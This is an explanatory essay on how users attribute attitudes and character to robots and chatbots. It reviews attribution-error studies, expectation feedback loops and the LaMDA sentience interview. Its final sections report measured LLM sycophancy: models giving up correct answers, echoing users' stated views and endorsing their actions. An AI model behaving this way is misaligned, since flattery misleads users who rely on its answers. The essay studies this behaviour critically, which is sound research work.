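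In *The Fundamental Attribution Error in Human-Robot Interaction*, Horstmann and Krämer (2022) had 394 participants watch a short film about soil and then take a quiz from the robot Pepper. Participants thought Pepper was live, but they were seeing recordings. The questions were hard to answer ("How big are sand grains?"), and after every two answers Pepper gave either warm praise or remarks such as "I am impressed by how bad you are at this."

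Half the participants had read that Pepper chose its feedback freely, and the other half had read that a programmer had set it in advance. All ratings below run from 1 to 5.

| Rating | Free | Pre-programmed | Praise | Insults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pepper is responsible for the feedback | 1.97 | 1.48 | 1.74 | 1.72 |
| Pepper acts on its own | 2.43 | 1.90 | 2.20 | 2.14 |
| Pepper is sociable (warm, kind and so on) | 3.10 | 3.05 | 3.88 | 2.27 |
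| The interaction was pleasant | 2.77 | 2.82 | 3.46 | 2.14 |

Participants held Pepper less responsible for the feedback when a programmer had written it, so they had understood the explanation. But insults lowered their ratings of the robot's sociability about as much when a programmer had written them as when Pepper had supposedly made them up. Horstmann and Krämer take this as a sign of the fundamental attribution error.

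That conclusion depends on treating the program as part of the robot's situation. But a machine's lasting tendencies arguably consist of its program, as a language model's consist of its weights. A robot programmed to insult people will insult the next person too, so "Pepper is rude" is a good prediction whoever wrote the program. The tenant's prompt is different because it doesn't carry over to the next user's conversation.

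Participants may also have used the adjectives to describe how Pepper behaved during the quiz more than what it is like in general. Someone who has just heard five insults can call Pepper "cold" and mean that it was cold to them. Ratings of Pepper as a companion, such as whether it could be a friend, differed by only 0.24 points between praise and insults, compared with 1.61 for the adjectives. Horstmann and Krämer suggest that the praise seemed insincere because many participants knew they had done badly.

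Another weakness of the study was that 63 participants wrongly answered at least one question about the set-up or the tone of the feedback, although excluding them barely changed the results.

### Judging a robot by the results of one's own choices

Users' own decisions can affect how they rate a machine even when the machine's behaviour is fixed. In *My Actions Speak Louder Than Your Words*, Gurney, Pynadath and Wang (2023) reanalysed two experiments in which people searched dangerous buildings in a simulation. A robot entered each building first and advised them whether to put on protective gear. Its sequence of good and bad advice followed a script, so two people with the same version of the robot got different results only because they made different choices.

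Afterwards, participants rated the robot's ability, benevolence and integrity on seven-point scales. The benevolence items included "The robot is concerned about my welfare." Gurney and colleagues tested whether the share of correct choices predicted these ratings, controlling for the version of the robot and how often people followed its advice. In both experiments, people who chose correctly more often rated the robot as more benevolent. Each additional correct choice was associated with a benevolence rating 0.13 points higher in the first experiment, which had 24 choices, and 0.10 points higher in the second, which had 45. The evidence that correct choices predicted ability ratings was weak, and they predicted integrity ratings only in the first experiment.

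The estimates for the second experiment allow a closer look at where the effect came from:

benevolence rating = constant + 4.52 × (share of correct choices) − 5.21 × (share of advice followed)

A correct choice meant either following good advice or ignoring bad advice. Following one more piece of bad advice lowers the share of correct choices and raises the share of advice followed, so the predicted rating falls by (4.52 + 5.21) / 45, or about 0.22 points. Following one more piece of good advice raises both shares, and the predicted rating hardly changes. So the people who thought worse of the robot were mainly those who had acted on its bad advice, not those who had received the same advice and ignored it.

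Their resentment is understandable, since bad advice could get them killed in the simulation, but it is poor evidence about the robot's benevolence because the robot had treated everyone alike. Gurney and colleagues suspect that people's feelings about their own results affected the ratings. The data are correlational and can't confirm this, since people who were better at spotting mistakes may have judged the robot differently for some other reason.

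The users in these experiments influenced the outcome, whereas someone who prompts a chatbot influences what it says. A person who asks a chatbot for reasons to quit her job, quits, and regrets it might similarly decide that the chatbot was careless with her. She would be misjudging it, because she asked for those reasons and made the decision herself.

### What each kind of question captures

These studies asked for several kinds of judgment, which do not always agree. Applied to the tenant, the main ones would be:

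| Measure | Question to the tenant | What it captures |
|---|---|---|
| Attributed attitude | What does the chatbot really think of rent control? | The direction and strength of the attitude she names |
| Confidence | How sure are you? | How strong the evidence feels to her |
| Cause rating | Did the answer come from the chatbot or from your prompt? | Which explanation she prefers |
| Predicted answer | What will it tell someone who asks a neutral question? | Whether she expects the leaning to last when the prompt changes |

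Measuring confidence alongside accuracy shows whether people realise how little they know. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), 28 people predicted GPT-4's answers to follow-up questions, first without and then with the model's explanation of its original answer. The explanations raised their average confidence from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%. They did worst on follow-ups that reversed a presupposition of the original question, getting 36% right without explanations and 40% with them. A user makes this kind of reversal by asking "why does rent control help tenants?" instead of "why does rent control harm tenants?"

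Cause ratings seem to be the most direct measure of correspondence bias, and psychologists relied on them heavily in the 1970s. Participants rated the cause of an action on a scale from "something about the person" to "something about the situation." Gilbert and Malone consider this scale badly flawed because every action has causes of both kinds. A hostage who denounces his country on television does so because of his captors but also because he wants to live, and a student activist who denounces hers at a rally acts on her convictions but is also influenced by her parents, teachers and audience. Gilbert and Malone compare the choice to asking whether a golf ball rolled because it was round or because someone hit it. People who agree about everything that happened may still give different ratings because of their habits of speech or point of view.

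The tenant could truthfully say that the chatbot argued against rent control because she asked it to, or because its developer trained it to do what users ask. Neither answer shows whether she thinks the chatbot opposes rent control. Swann and colleagues used a scale with the same weakness to ask why the woman had answered as she did, but their main results came from ratings of her personality.

Gilbert and Malone prefer a method that Michael Storms used in 1973. He asked people how friendly, talkative, nervous and dominant someone had been in a conversation, and then how that person generally behaved. People who thought the behaviour came from a lasting trait should expect more of it elsewhere. Storms also used the person-or-situation scale, but its ratings explained only 13% of the variation in these predictions, so the scale alone would have revealed little about how participants expected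 the person to behave.

Researchers can avoid the forced choice by asking about each cause separately. In *Folk-Psychological Interpretation of Human vs. Humanoid Robot Behavior* (Thellman, Silvervarg and Ziemke, 2017), 90 students saw pictures of either a person or a robot, both called Ellis, doing things in a kitchen such as mopping the floor or burning a cake. The students judged how plausible seven types of explanation were. Their judgments of the person and the robot were mostly similar, but they found goals and dispositions more plausible as causes when Ellis was human.

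This looks like the opposite of Edwards and Edwards's result, in which people inferred more from the robot's speech than from the human's. The difference may be due to the very different behaviours the studies used. It is also possible that people readily say what a robot's attitude is while doubting that attitudes explain much of what robots do. If so, an attitude rating may mean less for a robot than the same rating does for a person.

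### Whether people mean what they rate

Asking people to rate a writer's attitude can also encourage them to infer one. *The Perceived Value of Constrained Behavior* found that people inferred a writer's attitude from an essay they had just called useless, and it attributes this partly to the task. The researcher supplies an essay and asks for the writer's attitude, which implies that the essay is relevant. In a second experiment, people evaluated someone who had made such a judgment. They viewed a judge who had attributed a relatively extreme attitude to the writer considerably more favorably than one who had discounted the essay, even when the essay had been assigned. Participants who want to look perceptive therefore have a reason to give more extreme ratings.

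Questions about chatbots can also lead participants to attribute a view. "What does the chatbot really think of rent control?" implies that it thinks something. On a seven-point scale, participants have to mark 4 whether they believe it has no settled view, believe it favours a moderate policy, or have no idea. Researchers could offer "it has no settled view" and "I can't tell" as separate answers. If many people chose either one after reading a one-sided essay, the usual scale would be exaggerating over-attribution.

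In *Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?* (2026), the philosopher Uwe Peters asks what people mean when they say in a survey that a chatbot is conscious. He distinguishes ten attitudes that the same words could express, ranging from pretence to delusion. To attract customers, a company may pretend that its chatbot has feelings. Survey respondents may give the answer they think the researcher expects, fans of a companion app may be showing loyalty to other fans, and some users may be playing along as they would with a cartoon character. Others accept the claim as a working assumption, half believe it, or fully believe it.

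Peters distinguishes being willing to say something from treating it as true in one's own reasoning. He gives the example of American conservatives who told pollsters that Barack Obama was the Antichrist but did not act as if they believed it. Peters is writing about consciousness, but the distinction also applies to attitudes. When the tenant says that the chatbot is "against rent control", she may only mean that it gave her four arguments against rent control. She has over-attributed only if she reasons from the claim, for example by distrusting the chatbot's later summary of a housing report.

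People's ratings of a chatbot can change without a matching change in their behaviour. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025), videos that presented language models as companions led people to credit the models with more mental capacities. But which video people had watched made no large difference to how often their answers to factual questions agreed with a model's. The ratings may still have been sincere, since someone can think that a chatbot has feelings without thinking that it knows more facts.

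Instead of asking people for ratings, researchers can study what users type. *Who Attributes a Mind to Whom?* (2026) uses a language model and a written set of rules to label each message in which a user or an assistant attributes a mental state to itself or the other. Users often attributed mental states to the assistant by asking for its view. The users were simulated, and a real person who types "What do you think?" may just be using a familiar phrase. This method would find no attribution in the tenant's prompt, because she attributed an attitude to the chatbot only later, when talking to her friend.

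### Predictions, and the experiment nobody has run

Asking people to predict what the chatbot will say avoids several of these problems. Researchers can learn whether people expect an attitude to last without asking them to say that the chatbot has a mind, and can check the predictions by running the model. Predictions would also separate people who think Pepper opposes marijuana from those who are only describing what it said.

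Researchers have asked people for such predictions, but mostly about matters other than opinions. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (2024) measured how seeing a model answer one question changed people's beliefs about whether it would answer another correctly. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, their beliefs did not change. In a statistical model fitted to the data, the average chance of a change was 46% after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one. The study did not test opinions, but if they work similarly, people may generalise more from an answer that dismays them than from one they find reasonable.

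Two studies had people predict a chatbot's character from its system prompt. In Karny and colleagues' study, participants wrote the prompts themselves and misjudged most of the traits. In *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration* (2026), participants also predicted behaviour poorly from the system prompt, and seeing typical outputs did not make their predictions accurate. Displays of the model's internal activity improved their predictions, especially when the displays covered several turns of a conversation. In both studies, people predicted what a model would do with a given prompt in place, whereas over-attribution concerns what people expect once the prompt is gone.

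*Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions* (Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) is more typical of current work. Its 115 participants typed their own questions, but hidden instructions from the researchers determined how warm, competent or empathetic the chatbot was. On seven-point scales, participants rated the warmest version 1.31 points higher for human-likeness than the least warm, and the most competent version 2.31 points higher for trust than the least competent. These ratings may have been fair descriptions of each exchange. They can't show whether anyone took the warmth for a lasting trait, because they don't include predictions of how the model would behave under other instructions.

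No published experiment appears to have had users write a one-sided prompt, read a language model's answer, and then judge what the model thinks or what it would say without that prompt. The case that people over-attribute attitudes to chatbots they have prompted therefore rests on studies of people and robots, and on related mistakes people make about chatbots.

### An experiment with one-sided prompts

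Such an experiment would be fairly cheap to run. Researchers would pick a topic such as rent control and randomly assign each participant to ask a chatbot, in their own words, for either the case for it or the case against it. After participants read the answer, researchers would ask them: "Suppose 100 people each open a new conversation, with no saved memory, and ask whether rent control is a good policy. How many of the 100 answers will mostly oppose it?"

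The researchers would then ask the model in, say, ten neutral wordings, with 20 new conversations for each, and count the answers that oppose rent control. Over-attribution is the predicted gap between the two groups minus the actual gap:

over-attribution = (predicted share after "against" − predicted share after "for") − (actual share after "against" − actual share after "for")

In a new conversation, the model doesn't have the participant's earlier prompt, so the actual share must be the same for both groups and the actual gap is zero. The researchers could also ask for a second prediction, about the model's answer to a neutral question asked next in the same conversation. The actual gap there may be large, since GPT-4o's ratings of Putin changed a lot after it wrote an essay about him. The figures in these invented results are the percentages of answers that oppose rent control.

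| Participant asked for | New conversation: predicted | New conversation: actual | Same conversation: predicted | Same conversation: actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The case against | 68 | 40 | 72 | 58 |
| The case for | 36 | 40 | 38 | 30 |
| Gap | 32 | 0 | 34 | 28 |

Over-attribution is 32 points for new conversations and 6 points for the same conversation. These participants would predict well how the chatbot would go on talking to them, but poorly how it talks to other people. The tenant would be misjudging the chatbot in the same way when she described it to her friend.

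Comparing the two groups also removes errors unrelated to the prompt. Predictions for new conversations average 52%, but the true figure is 40%, so participants in general overestimate the model's opposition to rent control, perhaps because of something they read in the news. This error raises both groups' predictions by 12 points, so it doesn't affect the difference between them.

A careful participant would still predict a small gap. Using the tenant's earlier figures, a one-sided essay against rent control should move her from 50% to about 51% confidence that the model opposes it. If such a model opposes rent control in 80% of neutral answers and other models do in 20%, she should predict a 50.5% chance that a neutral answer will oppose it after asking for the case against, and 49.5% after asking for the case for. The gap should therefore be one point, so nearly all of the 32-point gap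 would be a mistake.

The researchers would need about 100 people in each group to detect a 10-point gap reliably, assuming predictions within a group have a standard deviation of 25 points. A bonus for accurate predictions would give participants a reason to report what they really expect, which should weaken the pressures that Peters and *The Perceived Value of Constrained Behavior* describe. Using several topics and models would be better than using one of each, because people may already know what a famous chatbot says about a famous controversy.

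Two more groups could test whether writing the prompt matters. One would read another participant's prompt and answer, and the other would read only the answer. If the gap is smallest among the writers, people make some allowance for their own influence. If the gap is just as large among the writers as among those who read the prompt, writing it does not reduce the error.

Random assignment might make the experiment underestimate the problem, because an instruction to ask for the case against rent control reminds participants that their prompt shaped the answer, a reminder the tenant didn't have. Researchers could instead let people ask whatever they like about rent control and sort the prompts afterwards. But people who ask hostile questions may already hold different views of chatbots, which would confound the comparison. Running both versions would show how much the instruction affects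 people's judgments.

The same method could check whether people notice real leanings. Suppose one model opposes rent control in 75% of its answers to neutral questions and another in 25%, an actual gap of 50 points. Each participant asks one of the models a neutral question and reads a single answer. A careful participant who thinks that half of all models oppose rent control 80% of the time and half 20% should predict 68% opposition after reading an answer against it and 32% after reading one in favour. Averaged over the answers each model gives, the predictions are 59% for the first model and 41% for the second. The predicted gap is only 18 points and the score is −32, even though the participants reasoned well, because one answer carries too little information to reveal the full difference. Participants who read ten answers to neutral questions should predict a gap much closer to 50 points.

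## How a user's expectations shape the character the chatbot shows

In most of the experiments so far, a researcher decided what people would ask or hear. In ordinary use, people choose their own words, and their existing beliefs about the chatbot affect what they say.

Suppose a tenant's neighbour tells her that her chatbot is cold and unhelpful. When she has a question about her deposit, she types, "I know you'll just give me legal boilerplate, but can my landlord keep my deposit?" The model is now continuing a text in which an irritated person expects a dry answer, so a short, formal reply about the law becomes more likely. That reply sounds to her like the chatbot her neighbour described. Her next message is curter, so the next reply probably stays formal too. Another tenant, whose neighbour called the same chatbot kind, might begin by explaining how worried she is. The chatbot would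 probably give her the same legal information with some sympathy, and more sympathy after she thanked it.

After ten minutes, each tenant can accurately quote a conversation that matches what her neighbour said, but that conversation is weak evidence of the model's character. Suppose a cold model answers the irritable message formally 90% of the time and a warm model does so 80% of the time (both figures are invented). One formal reply should then raise the estimate of the tenant who sent it that the model is cold from 50% to 53%. If she treated ten formal replies as independent evidence, she would reach 76%, which is too high because the earlier formal replies partly caused the later ones to be formal.

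This loop works only if the user's expectation changes what they write, the wording changes the reply, and the user takes the reply as a sign of the chatbot's character. The evidence is better for some of these steps than for others.

### Choosing questions that fit the expectation

The human precedent comes from four studies in *Hypothesis-Testing Processes in Social Interaction* (Snyder and Swann, 1978). In the first, 58 women at the University of Minnesota each received a card describing a typical extrovert or a typical introvert. They then chose 12 questions from a list of 26 to find out whether a stranger fitted the description. Student raters had already sorted the list into 11 questions people would typically ask a known extrovert, 10 they would ask a known introvert, and 5 neutral ones.

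The women chose more of the questions that matched the trait they were testing for, whether extroversion or introversion. It made no noticeable difference whether the card supposedly summarised the stranger's own personality test or just described a familiar type.

In the second study, 40 interviewers each asked a real person the questions they had chosen. Twelve judges, who knew nothing about the cards, then heard recordings of the answers without the questions. They rated the people whose interviewers had tested for extroversion as more extroverted, confident, poised and energetic than the others. The interviewers' choice of questions had changed how the people they interviewed came across, even to listeners with no prior expectation. Swann and colleagues later found that hearing the questions too does little to help listeners allow for their influence.

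In the other two studies, Snyder and Swann looked for conditions that would make people choose a more even mix of questions. Telling participants that only 7 of the 30 women in the stranger's sorority were extroverts made them less confident that she was one, but they asked much the same questions as participants who heard that 23 were. Offering a $25 prize for the most informative set of questions did not produce a more balanced mix either. Only two of the 30 women competing for it planned equal numbers of extrovert and introvert questions.

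The list itself may have produced some of this. Most of its questions presupposed a trait, such as "What things do you dislike about loud parties?", and the neutral ones included a question about charities. A participant who wanted a question that extroverts and introverts would answer differently had few options. A chatbot user can ask whatever she likes, so the studies don't show how often she would choose a one-sided question. Snyder and Swann also did not ask the interviewers what they had concluded. They relied instead on Swann's dissertation, in which people who had tested a hypothesis this way regarded it as confirmed.

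### A caring, neutral or manipulative chatbot

In 2023, Pat Pataranutaporn, Ruby Liu and colleagues gave the first clear demonstration of the loop with a language model. MIT News' *Is AI in the eye of the beholder?* reports that 310 people talked to a mental health chatbot for about half an hour to decide whether they would recommend it to a friend. Beforehand, the researchers randomly gave each person one of three descriptions of the chatbot. According to Scientific American's *The Assumptions You Bring into Conversation with an AI Bot*, the descriptions presented it as an ordinary text-completion program without motives, a system trained to have empathy, or a manipulative system that would act nice to sell a service.

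Half of each group talked to a chatbot based on GPT-3, and the other half to a version of ELIZA, a 1960s program that follows fixed rules. That left only about 50 people for each combination of description and chatbot.

Afterwards, 88% of those given the caring description believed what they had read, compared with 79% of those given the neutral one and 44% of those given the manipulative one. Scientific American reports that most people in all three groups had the kind of experience the researchers had led them to expect, which is hard to reconcile with a figure below half for the manipulative description. Those given the caring description also rated the chatbot as better at giving mental health advice.

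People who thought the chatbot was caring wrote to it more positively, and its replies became more positive in turn. When people thought it was manipulative, the conversation became more negative. MIT News reports that these differences grew as the conversations went on.

Comparing people by the description they read is a stronger test of the loop than comparing them by what they believed afterwards, because the researchers could randomly assign only the descriptions. Someone who happened to have a friendly chat might have believed the caring description because of it. MIT News reports that the tone of the conversations also differed by description.

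Scientific American reports that users' expectations had no effect with ELIZA, while MIT News says more cautiously that the effects were larger with GPT-3. If expectations changed only how people read the replies, they should have mattered about as much for both programs. The difference fits the idea that the effect depends on a program whose replies follow the user's tone. But ELIZA may also have been too limited for anyone to see much kindness or cunning in it.

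A simple model shows why the program's sensitivity matters. Take one user who expects kindness and one who expects coldness, and call the difference in warmth between their messages the gap. Let a be the fraction of the gap that shows up in the replies, and let b be how far each user moves toward the tone of the reply she has just read. After one exchange:

new gap = old gap × (1 − b × (1 − a))

If b is 0.5 and the program's replies don't depend on tone at all (a = 0), the gap halves with every exchange and is almost gone after ten. If the replies reproduce 80% of the gap (a = 0.8), about 35% of it is left after ten exchanges. The gap grows only if the replies exaggerate it. At a = 1.1, it is 63% larger after ten exchanges. The growing differences in the experiment could therefore mean that GPT-3's replies exaggerated its users' tone, or that people began politely and only gradually wrote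 in the way they had expected to.

### Expecting a cleverer model

Expectations about a model are easy to create. The companion videos that raised people's ratings of language models' mental capacities were under five minutes long, and Chen, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions*, got the same result nine months later with 604 new participants. But participants gave these ratings without talking to a model, so the results cover only the start of the loop, when expectations form.

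*Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (Morabito, McDonald and colleagues, 2026) followed up the 2023 experiment by varying what people were told about a model's ability instead of its motives. Each of the 162 participants worked with one of six models, the strongest being GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. They first read an introductory page that described either their assigned model or a stronger or weaker one from the same company. They then used their assigned model to recreate an image, write a message to an employer and invent funny acronyms.

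Before the tasks, people whose page exaggerated the model's ability rated its intelligence at 5.46 out of 7, and those whose page understated it gave 4.79. After the tasks, both groups had moved toward the models' real abilities, but the gap had not fully closed. This is more striking than it looks, because the people with the exaggerated page were using weaker models on average. (The researchers could not exaggerate the strongest model or understate the weakest.)

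The same imbalance makes another result harder to interpret. On the acronym task, people who read the exaggerated page sent more and shorter messages and gave more orders, while those who read the understated page worked with the model more as a partner. Morabito and colleagues attribute this difference to what people had read, but people whose model keeps producing poor jokes will probably give more orders whichever page they read.

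The description did not significantly affect the quality of the finished work, which depended on the model. People's opinions of the model rose or fell according to whether it had met their expectations, and the quality of what they had made with it did not predict the change. However, the quality scores came from GPT-5 and agreed only loosely with those of human raters, who also agreed only loosely with one another. Noise in the scores could have hidden a real connection between quality and opinion.

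A friendly message can get a friendlier reply, but expecting a model to be clever did not make the work better. The loop should therefore be stronger for warmth and tone than for ability, where results soon contradict a wrong expectation. If the tenant's neighbour had told her that the chatbot was bad at arithmetic, a few sums would have shown whether that was true.

### How a message's style affects the reply

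The style of a user's message can by itself affect the reply, even if the model has no information about what she expects. In *Artificial Impressions*, Deas and McKeown (2025) looked for signs of a writer's apparent character in the internal activations of three small open-weight models. They had each model write about 275,000 messages from imaginary users with traits such as "friendly and meticulous". They then fed the messages back in, recorded the model's activations and trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to identify the traits from a weighted sum of those activations.

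The best probes distinguished warm writers from cold ones with 80 to 90% accuracy, and competent writers from incompetent ones with 75 to 85% accuracy. One message that a model wrote for a "vicious" and "lethargic" user included a prediction that the chatbot would offer generic nonsense or try to sell something, which is similar to the tenant's remark about boilerplate.

Deas and McKeown call these patterns impressions, but only by analogy with how people judge each other. Asking for them directly doesn't work. When the models were asked for their impression of a message's writer, they mostly answered "warm, competent", so their answers matched the intended traits hardly more often than chance.

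The probes also predicted how the models answered 2,000 opening messages from real conversations. The table compares messages that the probe classified with certainty as coming from a warm or competent writer with messages it classified with certainty as not coming from one. The figures are converted from Deas and McKeown's regression coefficients.

| Model | Odds of a higher quality rating, warm writer | Odds of a higher quality rating, competent writer | Number of hedging words, competent writer |
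|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2 (1B) | 2.9 times | 2.5 times | 0.35 times |
| Llama-3.1 (8B) | 1.6 times | 1.5 times | 0.31 times |
| OLMo-2 (7B) | 2.1 times | 1.4 times | 0.50 times |

A user whose messages look less competent will therefore tend to get answers with more words like "perhaps", and she may decide that the chatbot is evasive even if she didn't expect it to be. When Deas and McKeown compared matched texts in African American Language and mainstream white English, the probes scored the African American Language texts as much less competent and slightly less warm. Two people could give honest but conflicting accounts of the same chatbot because they write in different dialects.

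These results are correlations. Clear, polite messages may be easier to answer well, and the regressions controlled only for the length of the message and the reply. Researchers could test the link more directly by changing the activations that the probe reads while keeping the message the same. Another language model graded the answers, and nobody has shown that the pattern holds in the much larger models that most people use.

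Models can also bring their own assumptions to a conversation. *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy*, from 2026, reports that models asked to state their assumptions rated users as strongly seeking validation. These ratings matched what people expect from one another but not what they expect from an AI. So a user who wanted only information may get reassurance she didn't expect and take it for kindness on the chatbot's part.

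### A chatbot with the user's own personality

Researchers can also give a chatbot the user's character directly. In *Affiliation in human-AI interactions is based on shared psychological traits*, Castiello, Pitliya and colleagues (2026) had 100 people fill in a questionnaire on five personality traits, then talk to two versions of GPT-4.1. One version's system prompt contained the person's own scores, and the other's contained those scores with the signs reversed, so that an outgoing and anxious person got a reserved and calm chatbot. All participants knew they were talking to an AI.

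After 24 turns with each version, participants rated six statements such as "I felt that they understood me". They felt 0.57 standard deviations closer (a medium effect) to the version with their own personality, and 64% preferred it. The preference was stronger when the two versions differed more.

Similarity may not fully explain the preference, because the copy also wrote more positive messages and fewer negative ones. Most people describe themselves as fairly agreeable, so a chatbot with the opposite personality would be unpleasant for anyone to talk to. Consistent with this, agreeable participants showed the strongest preference for their copy.

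An earlier experiment in the same paper avoids some of this problem. One version of GPT-4 imitated an anxious person and wrote far more negative messages than a calm version. Participants preferred the calm version overall, but the more anxious they were, the closer they felt to the anxious one, though the correlation was modest (0.30). The anxious version's negativity should have made it less appealing, so similarity probably does matter.

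In that experiment, Castiello and colleagues gave the model only its instructions and the last eight turns, partly to keep its persona from drifting toward the participant's language. Ordinary chatbots have no such limit, so a long conversation can move them toward the user's style even without a questionnaire. The researchers did not test whether participants took the personality for a lasting trait. Anyone who did would have been mistaken, because the personality changed from one participant to the next.

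In *Understanding Fortunetelling with Large Language Models in China* (2026), seventeen users noticed that the model adapted its fortune readings to their tone and expectations, and they largely accepted this. One user put off resigning because the reading agreed with their existing worries.

### Blake Lemoine's interview with LaMDA

Blake Lemoine, an engineer at Google, is the best-known example of a user who drew a conclusion about a chatbot's character. His job was to test the company's language model LaMDA for prejudice, for example against particular religions. He told NPR that he then continued the conversations for his own edification, and added, "And then one day it told me it had a soul" (Michigan Public, 2022). In June 2022 he published an interview with the model and said he believed it was sentient.

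The interview *Is LaMDA Sentient?* (Lemoine, 2022) opens with LaMDA introducing itself as a friendly and helpful "automatic language model". The claims that made it famous came later, in reply to questions that already contained much of what LaMDA said. Dazed quotes the exchange about telling people at Google, Pasanek quotes the one about the soul, and Futurism's *I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* quotes the one about being human.

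| Subject | What Lemoine or his collaborator had already said or assumed | What LaMDA's reply added |
|---|---|---|
| Telling people at Google | It was sentient and would like more people to know | It was "in fact, a person" |
| Its consciousness | It had one, whose nature it could describe | It knew that it existed, wanted to learn, and was sometimes happy or sad |
| Its soul | It had one, which came either all at once or gradually | It became self-aware first, and the soul developed over years |
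| Religion | It might be a religious or spiritual person | It was spiritual but had no beliefs about deities |
| Being human | Its wish for acceptance sounded "so human" | It was human at its core |

LaMDA added some details that nobody had suggested, such as the claim that self-awareness came before the soul. But a fluent writer would add such details to fill out the premise, and each one could shape the replies that followed. Lemoine also openly invited such claims. According to the London Review of Books' *The Gospel according to LaMDA*, he repeatedly asked for things that might "show off your version of sentience", and his collaborator greeted a fable about a wise old owl with "Wow that's great."

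The published text also differs slightly from what LaMDA received. Lemoine says he and his collaborator combined several conversations and edited some of their own prompts for readability, but never edited the replies. Readers can see which prompts were changed but not the original wording, so they can't judge how far it led the model.

A language model trained on human writing would probably give such replies whether or not it was sentient, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1 and the interview should barely change anyone's mind. Lemoine could have learned more by starting a fresh conversation with the opposite premise, that LaMDA would like people to know it was not sentient. Even if LaMDA had still claimed to be sentient, that would have shown only a steady tendency to make the claim, not that it had feelings. Newer models' reports about themselves also follow suggestion. In *LLM Self-Explanations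 Fail Semantic Invariance* (2026), describing a tool as a source of relief changed how unpleasant models reported their situation to be, although the tool had not changed the task.

Lemoine's belief that LaMDA was sentient rested on his religious convictions, according to a report quoted in Mind Matters (2022), and he did not claim to have scientific proof. He has described himself as a Christian mystic priest. Theos' *Is there anybody in there?* (2022) reports his argument that there could be no scientific evidence on the question because sentience has no accepted scientific definition, so people have to draw on personal, spiritual or religious beliefs. He thought his opponents were doing so too. In a post quoted by AI and Faith, he wrote that his boss would never accept that a program could be a person, and that this was faith and not science. Google replied that its team had reviewed his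 concerns and found no evidence that LaMDA was sentient and "lots of evidence against it", according to *The Google engineer who thinks the company*.

Blake Lemoine's argument about definitions has some merit, since no agreed test could have settled whether LaMDA was sentient. But it also means the interview can't count as evidence for sentience. If his religious beliefs already made a soul in a machine seem likely to him, they can explain his conclusion without LaMDA's answers. The conversation in which LaMDA first mentioned a soul could be better evidence if it raised the subject unasked, but by his own account he had been asking it about religion.

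## What users conclude from a chatbot that agrees with them

Lemoine built his assumptions into his questions, but many users state their opinion outright. Suppose the tenant opens a new conversation and types, "I think rent control harms tenants. Am I right?" The chatbot replies that she has a good point and lists four reasons. She might conclude that the chatbot shares her view. She might also conclude that an impartial source has checked it and found it correct.

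A user who opposes rent control may conclude from a chatbot's agreement that it shares her view, or that her view is right. These conclusions need different evidence. The chatbot shares her view if its default stance is against rent control, even if it has no good grounds for that stance. Its agreement is evidence that she is right only if it would have been less likely to agree had she been wrong.

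People can also believe a chatbot is impartial without believing it has opinions. The Star's *Seeking a sounding board* (2026) quotes a user who valued a chatbot's advice because it was "based on analysis and data, not human emotions". Believing the chatbot is impartial still attributes a disposition to it, because an impartial adviser would give both people in a quarrel the same verdict.

### How much agreement reveals

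A human flatterer may bring up a flattering subject unprompted. Du, Xie and colleagues (2025) point out in *Alignment Without Understanding* that a chatbot's sycophancy typically appears only after the user has stated a view. Researchers can therefore measure it by how far the answers follow whatever view the user states.

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, did this with GPT-5.4-mini under four sets of instructions, which they call personas. As the objective persona, the model was instructed in its system prompt to put accuracy ahead of agreement. As the soft-sycophantic persona, it was instructed to be supportive and criticize only gently, and as the hard-sycophantic persona, to agree even at the expense of the facts. The baseline persona had no such instructions.

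On one benchmark, each question had two possible answers and the user stated a view first. A model that ignored the user would match that view about half the time. The objective persona matched it 54.8% of the time, the baseline 71.7% and the hard-sycophantic persona 89.5%.

A simple model shows what these rates imply for the tenant. Suppose a chatbot has a firm view on every question, shares the user's view half the time, and sometimes gives way when it doesn't. Then:

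P(it shares her view | it agrees) = 0.5 / agreement rate

If a chatbot agrees with a user who thought it 50% likely to share her view, she should raise that estimate to 91% for the objective persona, 70% for the baseline and 56% for the hard-sycophantic persona. Agreement is even weaker evidence if many chatbots have no settled view. Disagreement would be much stronger evidence, because in this model only a chatbot that holds the opposite view can disagree.

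To judge whether she is right about rent control, she also needs to know how accurate the chatbot is. Suppose its own view is correct 80% of the time. If it never gave way to users, its agreement should raise her confidence in her opinion from 50% to 80%. But the baseline's agreement rate implies that it gives way in about 43% of the cases where it disagrees, so its agreement should raise her confidence only to 62%.

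A chatbot's praise also tells users very little about their work if they have already said they like it. Naveed and Fain had the model comment on arguments, mathematical work and poems, with and without a remark from the user. Excluding ties, the baseline's feedback was more positive with the remark than without it in 94.7% of comparisons when the user claimed to really like the work, and in 2.2% when the user claimed to really dislike it.

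### Measured rates of sycophancy

Published rates of sycophancy vary widely, partly because researchers count different things. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) lists agreement with false claims, endorsement of users' actions in personal conflicts, support for their political views, and failure to question how they frame a situation.

Iyer (2025), in *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'*, reports that three models behaved sycophantically in 58% of a set of exchanges about mathematics and medicine. That figure includes cases where the model gave in to a user who was right. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, cite a narrower finding from the same research, that models abandoned a correct answer for a wrong one in 14.7% of cases.

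In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) measured how often models endorse what users have done. They gave 11 models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had blamed the poster in every case, but the models cleared the poster 51% of the time on average. The models therefore often disagreed with the forum, but this is weaker evidence that they favour the user, because choosing between the two verdicts at random would have cleared the poster about 50% of the time.

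On general requests for advice, the models endorsed the user's actions 47% more than human advisers, who did so in 39% of cases. These rates count only answers that explicitly took a side, which the median model did in 885 of its 3,027 answers.

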